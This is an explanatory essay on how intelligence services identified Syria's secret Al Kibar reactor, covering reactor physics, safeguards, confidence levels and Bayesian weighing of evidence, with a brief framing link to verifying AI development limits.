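# How Syria's secret reactor at Al Kibar was identified, and whether a hidden AI programme could be identified the same way

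## The reactor, the plutonium route to a bomb, and how intelligence judgements are graded

Al Kibar was a nuclear reactor that Syria secretly built in its eastern desert, near the Euphrates. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before it had ever run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear material and facilities, calls the site Dair Alzour; the press usually writes Deir ez-Zor. By the time of the strike, American intelligence officials had given President George W. Bush a four-part judgement, which they later described to reporters in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008): the building was a reactor, North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear matters, they were cooperating on this reactor, and it was meant to supply a weapons programme. The officials had high confidence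 in the first part and low confidence in the last. The IAEA physically confirmed the reactor in 2026, when it uncovered about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria, most of it reactor fuel. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reported the find and quoted the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

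Inspectors under an agreement to limit AI development would face a similar task, because a data centre is also a plain building whose use outsiders have to infer. How far the comparison holds depends on what made the reactor recognisable, starting with its role in making a bomb.

### From ore to plutonium

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The US-Korea Institute's *Nuclear Security 2012* explains that the uranium route requires no reactor, because a country can raise the share of the easily split isotope uranium-235 to about 90 per cent, usually with centrifuges. The plutonium route requires a reactor to make the plutonium and a chemical plant to extract it from the used fuel. North Korea took the plutonium route in the 1980s, and Syria would have used Al Kibar for the same route.

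The plutonium route starts with uranium mining. In North Korea, a tonne of ore holds about one kilogram of uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Introduction to Reactors and Fuel Cycle* (2014), so a reactor that takes 50 tonnes of uranium needs about 50,000 tonnes of ore. Mills near the mines concentrate the uranium into a powder called yellowcake. In the next step, fuel fabrication, chemists convert the yellowcake into uranium dioxide, then uranium tetrafluoride and finally metal, which they press into rods and seal inside magnesium-alloy tubes called cladding.

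Inside the reactor, some uranium-235 nuclei split and release neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more nuclei and keep the reaction going. Others strike uranium-238, the heavier isotope that makes up nearly all of the fuel. A uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron becomes unstable and decays into neptunium and then plutonium, as VERTIC, CNS and RUSI's *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure* explains. After a few years, the operators take out the fuel rods and leave them in a pond to cool. The rods are so radioactive by then that machines have to move them.

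The plutonium is still in the rods, mixed with uranium and highly radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates it from both. Workers behind heavy shielding strip the cladding, dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and use a solvent to extract the uranium and plutonium together, then separate the two. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre, this happens in a building with a processing hall 200 metres long. The plant turns the plutonium into metal and sends it to other organisations, evidently under military control, which make it into weapons.

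The steps can take place at different sites, and none of the early ones yields a bomb on its own. Natural uranium metal cannot be used directly in a weapon, Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, said in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). A reactor does not yield a bomb without reprocessing either. The American officials knew of no reprocessing plant in the Al Kibar region, which was a major reason for their low confidence about weapons.

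The lack of a reprocessing plant was arguably weaker evidence of peaceful intent than it first appears. Fuel clad in magnesium alloy corrodes in water, so an operator must eventually reprocess it, as Braun, Hecker and colleagues (2016) point out in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework*. That applies to a peaceful operator too. The need was also some way off in 2007, because the first Syrian fuel would have spent perhaps two or three years in the reactor, and Yongbyon's director told the Stanford visitors that lightly used fuel could sit safely in a pond for up to five more.

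### Graphite, natural uranium and the Yongbyon reactor

Al Kibar was a gas-cooled graphite-moderated reactor, a type that runs on natural, unenriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. A splitting nucleus releases fast neutrons, which seldom split another uranium-235 nucleus before something else absorbs them. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material whose nuclei slow the neutrons that bounce off them. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many to sustain a reaction in natural uranium, so most power stations, which use ordinary water, burn uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Graphite is a form of carbon, which absorbs very few neutrons. With enough pure graphite around the fuel, and carbon dioxide to carry off the heat, natural uranium can sustain the reaction.

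A gas-graphite reactor appeals to a country without enrichment plants because it needs no enriched uranium. It also needs no heavy water, a costly alternative to graphite as a moderator. Arms Control Wonk's *Why Does North Korea Have a Gas-Graphite Reactor?* (2009) gives the usual explanation, which came from the North Koreans themselves, that these features make it an ideal first reactor.

It also suits the production of plutonium for weapons. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into isotopes that bomb designers do not want. Engineers measure the exposure in megawatt-days of heat per tonne of fuel. North Korean officials have said they usually discharge their fuel at 600 to 700, whereas VERTIC, CNS and RUSI put the figure for a water-moderated power reactor at about 22,000. A power company that discharged its fuel as early as North Korea does would waste most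 of the energy in it.

Analysts compared Al Kibar with the Yongbyon reactor, a small plutonium-producing reactor that North Korea has operated, with interruptions, since 1986. The Institute for Science and International Security puts its nominal power at up to 25 megawatts of heat. North Korea prefers to call it a five-megawatt reactor, after its electrical output, a name it adopted in the early 1990s while still denying any military purpose. Outsiders at first believed the reactor's thermal power was 20 megawatts, but the control room dials showed 25 when the Stanford delegation visited in January 2004.

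The core holds about 50 tonnes of natural uranium in some 8,000 rods, each 60 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick, stacked up to ten deep in about 800 vertical channels. The surrounding graphite weighs 300 tonnes. The operators load the rods from above, so the top of the reactor is a regular grid of tube openings, a detail that became important in 2007. Braun and colleagues estimate that the reactor can make 6 kilograms of plutonium a year in the best conditions. The Institute for Science and International Security assumes 2 to 5 kilograms per weapon, so a year's output would be enough for one to three bombs. Irradiating 50 tonnes of fuel to 600 megawatt-days per tonne takes 30,000 megawatt-days, or 1,200 days at full power. That is a little over three years, which is consistent with the three years Braun and colleagues give as the standard life of a core.

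The design descends from Calder Hall, a British station of the 1950s that made both electricity and plutonium for weapons. Ri Hong Sop, Yongbyon's director, insisted to his Stanford visitors that North Koreans had completed the design by 1973 with no outside help. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea*, the North Koreans have also confirmed that they modelled the reactor on Calder Hall. Both claims can be true, because engineers can copy a published design without help. Syria could in principle have done the same, a possibility that a reporter raised at the 2008 briefing.

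### What Syria had to declare

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state without nuclear weapons may build a reactor for peaceful use if it accepts safeguards. These are the declarations, inspections and monitoring that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Syria's safeguards agreement has been in force since 18 May 1992, according to the IAEA, so it applied throughout the Al Kibar project.

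States have argued over how early they must declare a new nuclear facility. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) notes that Iran's arrangement in 2002 required it to disclose a facility only six months before nuclear material went in. Syria could not rely on such a rule. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) recalls that in 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, found that the undeclared construction itself counted as non-compliance, whether or not fuel had reached the site. Syria maintained that the destroyed building had a conventional military function. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* quotes the IAEA's reply that the agreement "places no limitation on Agency access" merely because a place may be military.

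To find Syria in violation, the IAEA had to establish only that the building was a reactor and that Syria had not declared it. It did not have to establish what Syria wanted the plutonium for, which was harder to determine.

### Confidence and probability

American analysts label a judgement with a word for its probability, such as "likely", and with a confidence level of high, medium or low, which states how much good evidence supports it. The National Intelligence Council, which drafts the American agencies' joint assessments, gave the clearest definitions from the period in an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme completed in November 2007, two months after the strike. Treverton reprints them.

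| Confidence level | Meaning in the November 2007 estimate |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement may still be wrong. |
| Medium (the estimate uses "moderate") | The sources are credible and the information plausible, but its quality or corroboration falls short of what high confidence needs. |
| Low | The information is doubtful, too fragmentary or too poorly corroborated for solid inference, or the sources raise serious concerns. |

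In 2007 the probability words were ranked from "remote" to "almost certainly" but had no numbers attached. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, now assigns them percentages in its rules, *Analytic Standards* (2015): 55 to 80 per cent for "likely", 80 to 95 for "very likely" and 95 to 99 for "almost certain". The IAEA is not bound by that scale, so its 2011 judgement that Al Kibar was "very likely" a reactor does not imply a percentage.

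Two predictions show the difference between the labels. A person who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about five hundred heads will put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 per cent. She may also give each side a 50 per cent chance in a match between two teams she has never heard of. The probabilities are equal, but she has a great deal of evidence about the coin and almost none about the match, so a single remark about an injured goalkeeper would shift her estimate for the match.

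In practice, probability and confidence are hard to separate. The National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, calls them separate but not separable and illustrates this with two invented forecasts. It makes sense to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but not to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because thin evidence cannot justify near-certainty. Jeffrey Lewis had made a similar complaint on Arms Control Wonk (2008) about a line in the Iran estimate expressing low confidence that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. He asked how such poor evidence could make the conclusion probable. The agencies have also disagreed about what goes into a confidence level. All of them put the quality of sources first, but some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question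 or the chance of deception. ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence.

The fourth judgement on Al Kibar, that the reactor was for weapons, shows this difficulty. The officials believed it because they could see no other sensible use for the reactor, but they had detected no other part of a weapons programme. One of them told reporters that low confidence was "not more or less sure", and only marked how much evidence supported a judgement. He was right that "low confidence" did not mean "improbable". But a belief that rests on ruling out alternatives is only as good as the list of alternatives, so readers had reason to be less sure that the reactor was for weapons than that the building was a reactor.

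### Weighing one piece of evidence, and then a second

Confidence levels describe a whole body of evidence. Odds make it easier to see how far a single item should move a judgement. Sherman Kent, who shaped American intelligence analysis after the Second World War, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what "serious possibility" of attack meant in an estimate on Yugoslavia. Kent answered that he personally had in mind odds of about 65 to 35, or a probability of about 65 per cent.

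New evidence changes odds by a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone wonders whether the local library is shut today. It is shut on about one in four days like this, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. A neighbour says it is shut. She would say so nine times in ten if it were shut, and one time in ten, by mistake, if it were open, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives posterior odds of 9 to 3. The probability that the library is shut has risen from 25 per cent to 75 per cent.

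Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however striking it is. Signatures, which are observable features that an activity tends to produce and other activities seldom do, have ratios well above 1. One example is warm water flowing out of the Yongbyon reactor's cooling system, which analysts use to judge whether the reactor is running. They also watch for smoke from the coal-fired plant that serves the reprocessing building, but the plant may be burning coal only to heat the building, so smoke should change the odds less.

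The ratio also depends on which hypothesis is being tested. Al Kibar's likeness to Yongbyon was strong evidence that the building was a reactor. It was somewhat weaker evidence of North Korean help, since Syrian engineers working alone from the old British design might have produced a similar layout. The officials answered that only North Korea had built such a reactor in the previous 35 years.

Suppose the neighbour's husband also says that the library is shut. If he walked past it himself, his report has its own ratio. If that ratio is also 9, the odds go from 3 to 1 up to 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. If he is only repeating what his wife told him, he would say the same thing whether the library was shut or open, so his ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 75 per cent. In general, analysts should multiply the first ratio by the ratio of the second item *given the first*. They may multiply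 the two separate ratios only when the items are independent, meaning that once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed, one item does not change the probability of the other.

That caution applies to Al Kibar. Much of the case rested on several dozen handheld photographs, taken inside and outside the building, which American intelligence had obtained by the spring of 2007. They showed a steel-lined reactor vessel, the grid of tubes on top of it, and the building's outline before the Syrians hid it behind false walls. The likeness to Yongbyon came largely from the same photographs. These four pieces of evidence should not be given separate ratios and multiplied, because a forger able to stage one of these features could probably have staged the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that even with no reactor there had been one chance in a hundred of such a set of fakes reaching the analysts. The ratio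 for the whole set could then not exceed 100, however many reactor parts the photographs showed. Only evidence from other sources could raise it further, such as satellite and aerial images, or reports of North Korean visitors that had reached the agencies years before the photographs did.

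## 1997 to 2006: North Korean contacts and an unidentified building

In 2001 American intelligence acquired information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. This information let analysts understand older reports, from which they concluded that the contacts had probably begun by 1997. At the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, an official gave that date as an estimate, "not court-of-law evidence". If he was right, Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria until he died in 2000, decided to work with North Korea, and his son Bashar inherited the project.

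According to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), Hafez had already tried to buy research reactors from Argentina and Russia in the 1990s, but both deals fell through under American pressure. These attempts made a secret purchase somewhat more plausible, though countries also buy research reactors for ordinary science.

### Judging the project by its visitors

By 2003 American analysts judged that the contacts were probably nuclear. They relied on who was meeting, because they did not know what the two countries were working on or exactly where, though they believed the sites were probably in Syria. Senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction at Al Kibar began in 2001.

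North Koreans also had a well-known reason to visit Damascus that was unrelated to reactors. Syria had bought Scud ballistic missiles from North Korea for many years, and the American officials said in 2008 that the two countries were still cooperating on missiles. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019), drawing on the German magazine Der Spiegel, reports that when Bashar al-Assad received a North Korean delegation soon after taking power, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought the talks were about improving Syria's conventional forces.

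The Syrians' identities did little to show whether their meetings with the North Koreans concerned a reactor or missiles. Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, an aide to Bashar al-Assad, was probably North Korea's main contact for the reactor. According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets*, he also handled strategic weapons and military ties with North Korea, so a meeting with him could as easily have concerned missiles. The North Koreans' identities were more informative, because managers from a plutonium centre would have little to contribute to a missile sale.

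Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 20 that Syria has a secret nuclear project, and a North Korean military delegation arrives. If such delegations come in nine years out of ten when there is a nuclear project, and in eight years out of ten when there are only missiles to discuss, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and the odds hardly change. Suppose instead that senior Yongbyon staff arrive, which would happen eight times in ten with a nuclear project and one time in twenty without. The ratio is 16, so the odds rise to 16 to 20, and the probability rises from about 5 per cent to 44 per cent. Further visits by the same people would add much less, because a harmless reason for one visit would probably explain the others.

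Even strong evidence of a nuclear project did not show that the project was a reactor. Yongbyon staff might have come to train Syrian scientists, sell uranium or advise on fuel fabrication. Syria also had publicly known nuclear research facilities, which its atomic energy officials could lawfully discuss with foreigners.

Intercepted phone calls may also have helped identify the site. Oleson repeats a Der Spiegel report that in the spring of 2004 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, noticed unusually heavy telephone traffic between North Korea and Syria, including calls between Pyongyang and Al Kibar, and passed the file to Israel. This account is hard to reconcile with the 2008 briefing, where officials said they had no location in 2003 and only a region in 2005. They were protecting their sources and may have left the calls out, but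 if an intercept had identified the site in 2004, the search should have started sooner.

The Open Source Center, an American agency that studied public material, later reviewed contacts between North Korea and Syria from 2005 to 2007. It found no obvious sign of covert military cooperation in the two countries' heavily censored media (Aftergood, 2008). This was very weak evidence against a secret project, since neither government would have let its press mention one.

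### The photograph of Chon Chibu and Ibrahim Othman

The American officials released one picture to support the personnel evidence. In *Intel Experts*, Gjelten describes it as showing two men posing cheerfully on a city street in front of a car with Syrian number plates. One is Chon Chibu, who ran the reactor fuel plant at Yongbyon, and the other is Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. American diplomats knew Chon from the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the officials' video showed the street picture beside one of him at the talks.

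The photograph is hard to explain by the missile trade, because Chon's job was making uranium fuel rods, which a Scud programme does not need. Othman's post also makes that explanation less likely. The photograph is therefore good evidence that nuclear officials of the two countries knew each other and had met in Syria.

The photograph is much weaker evidence about Al Kibar. The officials admitted that it was undated, so Chon might have visited before, during or after construction. The number plates show the country but not the purpose of the visit, and nothing in the street scene connects either man with Al Kibar. A reporter asked whether any pictures showed North Koreans at the reactor. The official began to say that there were some, then answered that none was "more compelling" than what he had already shown. Makovsky writes that the handheld photographs included North Korean workers at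 the site, which would be far better evidence, but the officials showed reporters no such picture.

The photograph probably played no part in the 2003 judgement either. Oleson, following a book by the Israeli journalist Yaakov Katz, says it was among the files that the Mossad copied from Othman's computer in March 2007. The American officials refused to say where any of their pictures came from. If Katz is right, the street photograph and the handheld photographs came from the same computer, so anyone who doubted one had reason to doubt the other. The older reports of visits from Yongbyon did not depend on that computer, though the public has never been able to examine them.

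### Purchases and a cargo

In 2002, according to the officials' video, North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. That year North Korea also sought a component for a gas-cooled reactor, and American analysts believed the component was meant for that site. Such a component would be more revealing than a visit, because it has hardly any other use. However, North Korea had its own gas-cooled reactor at Yongbyon, so analysts needed other information to link the component to Syria. The officials did not describe that information.

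Analysts probably also did not understand the purchase when it happened. In 2003 they still had no details of what the two countries were working on, but they would have had a very good idea if they had known that a part for a gas-cooled reactor was on its way to Syria. They probably made the connection afterwards, as they had with the contacts of the 1990s. Oleson, again citing Katz, adds that when the CIA reviewed its files in 2007, it found reports of mysterious shipments from North Korea to Syria as early as 2001.

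The officials qualified their claims about a 2006 cargo transfer more heavily. They said that a North Korean nuclear organisation and Syrians involved in the secret programme "reportedly" took part in moving cargo from North Korea, "probably" to Al Kibar. They did not say what the cargo was. Oleson also mentions a North Korean shipment of suspicious-looking pipes that was stopped in Cyprus in September 2006. Pipes have many uses, and this was presumably a different cargo, since a shipment held in Cyprus would not have reached the reactor.

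Tracking purchases is usually one of the better ways to find a weapons programme. Bowen, Dover and Goodman recommend it in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* because hardly any country can make everything it needs at home. Syria was a difficult case because it apparently had one main supplier, North Korea, a closed state that already made reactor parts and fuel, so Syrian agents had less need to approach foreign companies that might report them.

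Relying on North Korea also put the project's secrecy at risk. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Jeffrey Lewis wondered whether a Syrian review might conclude that the North Koreans had given the project away while supplying help that Syria could have found less conspicuously elsewhere. This is plausible, because until 2005 American analysts learned almost everything they knew about the project by watching North Koreans.

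### The search of overhead imagery

In 2005 American intelligence received indications that Syrians and North Koreans were working on a project in the part of eastern Syria where Al Kibar lies. Analysts searched overhead imagery of the area and, in 2005 or 2006, found a large building in a remote canyon near the Euphrates. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006, later told Makovsky that the building was "enigmatic".

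The analysts then searched older images for the building at an earlier stage. The only high-quality ones showed it already complete on the outside, with false walls and a light roof hiding the outline that resembled Yongbyon. A clear picture from a few years earlier might have settled the question.

An official said that outside a reactor he would have expected to see a massive electrical supply, massive ventilation and, most importantly, a cooling system. Analysts could see none of them at the building, and there turned out to be a separate explanation for each absence.

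Al Kibar had no visible power lines partly because the reactor was not designed to generate electricity. A power station needs lines and switching equipment to send electricity to customers, so their absence was good evidence that the building was not a power station. It was little evidence either way about whether the building held a reactor for making plutonium.

The builders had concealed the reactor's ventilation. Reactors of this kind usually have a tall stack to discharge air, and Lewis had argued before the 2008 briefing that a reactor without one could not be close to completion. He withdrew the argument in a post on Arms Control Wonk (2008), after American government experts identified what they took to be the air intakes, behind louvres at the top of two rectangular structures along one wall. They also identified what might have been the base of a stack.

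The reactor was to be cooled with water from the Euphrates, about 800 metres away. According to Hayden, workers laid the large pipes to the river in the spring of 2007. Oleson's account implies that satellites had seen a cooling station on the river somewhat earlier, but Hayden was in a better position to know. If his date is right, the pipes, which were the most revealing sign of a reactor, did not exist when analysts first studied the building.

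A missing signature is stronger evidence against a hypothesis the more likely it was to be visible if the hypothesis were true. If nine reactors in ten would show their cooling pipes at this stage of construction, and other buildings never have such pipes, their absence cuts the odds of a reactor to a tenth. Their absence would change the odds very little if the builders of a secret reactor normally left the pipes until last. Analysts in 2006 did not know how far along the project was or how carefully the Syrians were hiding it, so they could not tell how much weight to give the missing pipes.

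The site also had no guards, gates or visible anti-aircraft weapons, according to Code and Dagger's *4 Highlights from Israel's Secret Operation in Syria* (2018), which summarises Amos Harel and Aluf Benn's account in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Amnon Sofrin, who headed the Mossad's intelligence division, told Haaretz that the Syrians gave up the usual protection so that the building would pass for a factory. In *The Strike on Al Kibar* (Stein and Lewis, 2018), a podcast discussion of the Haaretz article, Lewis points out that imagery analysts use fences and air defences, among other things, to pick out important sites. The Syrians left these out and relied on the canyon for cover, which removed a signature that had nothing to do with nuclear engineering.

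Accounts differ on what the building was disguised as. Sofrin described a factory, other Israeli accounts a farm, and Lewis and Oleson an old fort with rubble lying around it. The Syrians may have cared less about any particular cover story than about making the place look unimportant. But a factory would have looked odd at the site they chose. Sofrin said that there was no settlement nearby and that only herdsmen had any reason to go there.

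The building's isolation made it suspicious but did not reveal its purpose. A remote building of that size could have been a weapons store, a missile workshop or a hall for uranium centrifuges. Bowen and colleagues point out that the size, layout and history of a facility allow some inferences, but intelligence services still have to find out what is happening inside.

### Israel's search after Libya

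Israeli intelligence reached the same building by a different route. A published document from September 2002 shows that military intelligence had just learned of secret projects within Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. According to the document, the information did not indicate an active military nuclear programme but raised suspicions that one was beginning (Fabian, 2022, *As Iran talks reach height, IDF reveals 2002 intel doc*). This careful judgement led to little. Iran had a much higher priority, as Amos Yadlin, who took over military intelligence in 2006, acknowledges in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* (Yadlin and Siman-Tov, 2018).

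Israeli intelligence changed its priorities after December 2003, when its chiefs learned from the news that the Americans and British had persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up a nuclear programme. Sofrin recalled telling his staff the next morning that they had failed twice, by missing both the programme and the eight months of negotiations to end it. Libya had bought its technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge equipment abroad. Military intelligence ordered a review of all the evidence it had filed without much analysis, and found reports that Khan had visited Syria, according to *Outside the Box* (Melman, 2018).

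Khan's visits were a misleading clue. Oleson notes that Hafez al-Assad had turned down Khan's offers, so analysts were right to look at Syria, but partly for the wrong reason. At first they also looked for the wrong technology. The cover of a 2004 intelligence paper showed a North Korean flag, a Pakistani flag and a question mark to represent the countries that might be helping Syria. Pakistani help would suggest centrifuges, and North Korean help a plutonium reactor. An officer whom Haaretz calls Major Y. argued against the prevailing focus on uranium enrichment and urged his colleagues to look for reactors too.

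A subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, investigated the intelligence failure over Libya against the wishes of the army's chief of staff. In July 2004 it warned that Syria was trying to develop a nuclear bomb, in a secret report of which only nine copies existed, according to *2004 warning about Syrian reactor was ignored, report finds* (Allon, 2018). The head of military intelligence at the time said in 2018 that he remembered no such discussions. Without the report's evidence, it is hard to know whether the subcommittee had found signs of a Syrian programme or had simply reasoned that what happened in Libya could happen in Syria.

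Yadlin and Siman-Tov say that a military intelligence team first suggested there might be a plutonium reactor near the Euphrates and then spotted the suspicious building, which analysts nicknamed "the cube". That order makes it less likely that the team made up the hypothesis to explain the building. But Yadlin was defending his own service, and a large search for odd buildings near a long river will often find one.

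The Mossad remained unconvinced for much longer. Its analysts had reported in February 2004 that Syria had a nuclear programme, according to Oleson, but its director, Meir Dagan, doubted them. Military intelligence did not run covert operations abroad, so in mid-2006 it told the Mossad of its suspicions and asked for help testing them.

The disagreement became open late that year, when John Negroponte, the American director of national intelligence, visited Mossad headquarters. Colonel Eli Ben-Meir of military intelligence showed him three slides on nuclear activity in Syria. Al-Monitor (2018), relying on an anonymous security source, reports that this infuriated Sofrin, who had not approved the subject because the Mossad had concluded there was no such activity. Negroponte's side also rejected Ben-Meir's assessment as unrealistic.

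However, both Sofrin and Ben-Meir told Melman in interviews that they had realised in late 2004 that something nuclear was happening in Syria. Sofrin may have later changed his mind, or he may have accepted a vague suspicion in 2004 but rejected a more definite claim in 2006. Memory and rivalry may also have affected their accounts. Israel's military censor did not let Israeli journalists tell the story until March 2018, and the two services immediately began to argue over who deserved the credit.

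The dispute over credit also affects the dates. Accounts differ on whether Israel first detected serious signs of a Syrian programme in late 2004, late 2005, January 2006 or late 2006. Tamir Pardo, a later director of the Mossad, told a conference that Israel learned of the reactor only through the material his agency obtained in 2007, more than five years after construction began, according to Israel Defense's *Former Mossad Chief on Syrian Reactor*. The 2002 document is better evidence of what military intelligence suspected than any of these recollections. But the army chose to publish it on the fifteenth anniversary of the strike, and Limor (2022), in *The IDF's laughable attempt to rewrite history on Syria*, objects that the same analysts had given the subject low priority.

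Several senior intelligence figures told Haaretz that missing the reactor for so long was Israel's worst intelligence failure since the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Harel and Benn report in *No Longer a Secret*. Yadlin and Siman-Tov reply that it would have been a failure only if the reactor had started up before Israel found it. That standard is generous, because the reactor was within months of being ready when Israel destroyed it. The Mossad's doubts in 2006 were more defensible than the years of inattention before them. Lewis thinks the doubts were reasonable, since the building could not be identified from outside.

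### What the evidence supported by the end of 2006

American analysts had good grounds to believe that North Korea and Syria were cooperating on something nuclear. Missile cooperation did not easily explain the visits from Yongbyon, and older reports suggested that the relationship had lasted nearly ten years. The analysts also had grounds to think that some of the work was in eastern Syria. The cube-shaped building was a reasonable candidate, but they could link it to the North Koreans mainly because it was in the right region and had no obvious purpose.

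Analysts had much less reason to call the building a reactor, and almost none to say what a reactor would be for, since they had found no other part of a weapons programme. Syria seemed to be hiding something, but it would have kept a missile project secret too.

The Americans' account of these years also needs some allowance for hindsight. The officials who gave it in 2008 already knew that the building was a reactor, and they said that later information had changed their reading of earlier reports. Two details suggest that the evidence seemed less clear at the time. Negroponte reportedly dismissed the Israeli slides in late 2006, three years after American analysts had judged the contacts probably nuclear. According to Makovsky, Vice-President Dick Cheney was still urging the agencies to look into a link between North Korea and Syria when the Israelis brought their evidence to Washington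 in 2007.

Ali Reza Askari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister, may have been another source. He disappeared in December 2006 or February 2007 and apparently defected to the United States. Oleson, again following Der Spiegel, says Askari confirmed that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme with North Korean help and Iranian money. The American officials did not mention him in 2008. They also said they knew of no nuclear connection between Iran and North Korea, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Iran paid for a North Korean reactor.

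The evidence justified a serious effort to find out what was in the building, but little more. The Mossad targeted Othman, who probably knew what it contained and regularly travelled to Vienna for IAEA meetings.

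## March 2007: photographs from inside the building

In early March 2007, Othman was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. According to Makovsky, Mossad agents entered his home there while he was out, copied files from his computer and were gone in less than an hour, leaving no trace. The files included roughly three dozen colour photographs from inside the building at Al Kibar. On 8 March, Dagan took the findings to Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister.

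The Mossad had little reason to expect such a find. Yadlin recalled that several of the agency's earlier operations around the world had "yielded nothing" (Shoval and Limor, 2018, *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site*). According to Limor, even the operation that produced the photographs succeeded "almost by accident".

### Differing accounts of the theft

Melman writes that the agents searched a hotel room in Vienna, not a home, and found 35 photographs. But he credits the New Yorker, which published Makovsky's article. Haaretz also quoted the magazine, apparently because Israeli officials would not confirm the burglary, as Code and Dagger explains. These later accounts therefore add little support to Makovsky's, which drew on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials.

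Two other versions put the theft in London. In Salon's *How Israel destroyed Syria's Al Kibar nuclear reactor* (2009), which reprints Der Spiegel's investigation, agents install spyware on a Syrian official's laptop in a Kensington hotel in late 2006. They find construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs. Ynetnews' *The long road to Syria*, which introduces a book on the strike, describes a similar burglary at the end of July 2007. That is too late, because Dagan had shown the photographs to American officials that spring. The 2006 date is hard to reconcile with the Mossad's doubts at the time.

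Olmert (2026) gives a newer version in *The Officer Who Exposed the Reactor in Syria Was Almost Thrown Out of the Mossad*. In this version, a USB stick takes the place of the computer, and a woman agent took it from a senior Syrian's hotel room. He also describes a Mossad officer called Anat, whose superiors told her she was wasting her time on a chicken coop until she took her case to people above them. Olmert is a good witness to what he received in March 2007, but he probably knew the details of the burglary only from the Mossad.

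All these accounts say the files came from a senior Syrian official. That matters more than whether they were obtained in Vienna or London, or from a laptop or a USB stick, which makes little difference to the photographs' value. The first press reports suggested a different source. ABC News' *The Case for Israel's Strike on Syria* (2007) reported that a possible spy inside the complex had taken the pictures, and Gjelten still described them that way in April 2008.

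A spy may invent material to earn money or please his handlers. A Syrian official had no obvious motive to fill his own computer with fakes, though someone else could have planted them. The pictures also showed the inside of the building at different stages of construction. Builders keeping a record are more likely to have taken such pictures than a spy on a single visit, so Makovsky's account is more plausible than ABC's here too.

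American officials would not say whether their own agencies had obtained the photographs or another country had supplied them. When a reporter asked at the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, an official replied that he was "only free to say that we acquired the photos". A few months later, in a speech that Arms Control Wonk reproduced, Hayden said that a report from a "foreign partner" had first identified the reactor. According to Salon, the Israelis were angry that the CIA had shown the pictures to outsiders, because the pictures gave clues to the Mossad's sources.

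This secrecy limited what anyone outside government could check. Just before the briefing, Jeffrey Lewis asked in *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (Lewis, 2008) who had taken the pictures, when and why, and how the Israelis had got a copy. He accepted that the presumption would now shift towards a reactor if the pictures' origin, interpretation and timing all held up. The officials said a good deal about what the pictures showed and how analysts had tested them, but nothing about where they came from.

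### The reactor parts, compared with Yongbyon

The most revealing photograph shows the top of the reactor vessel before workers poured concrete around a grid of vertical tubes. Some tubes were for control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop the chain reaction. Others were for refuelling and gave access to the fuel channels. In the finished building, the ends of the tubes would form a regular pattern of holes in the floor of the reactor hall. Hardly any other kind of plant needs such a pattern of holes through a thick concrete floor.

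The officials put this photograph beside one of Yongbyon, where the tube openings had a similar arrangement. In an article that Lewis quotes, the Washington Post had reported a closer match, with a "virtually identical configuration and number of holes". Any reactor of this type needs a grid of tubes, but designers can choose how many, so if the numbers matched too, the two reactors very probably shared a design. The officials gave reporters no count, so the public evidence supports only the claim that the arrangements were similar.

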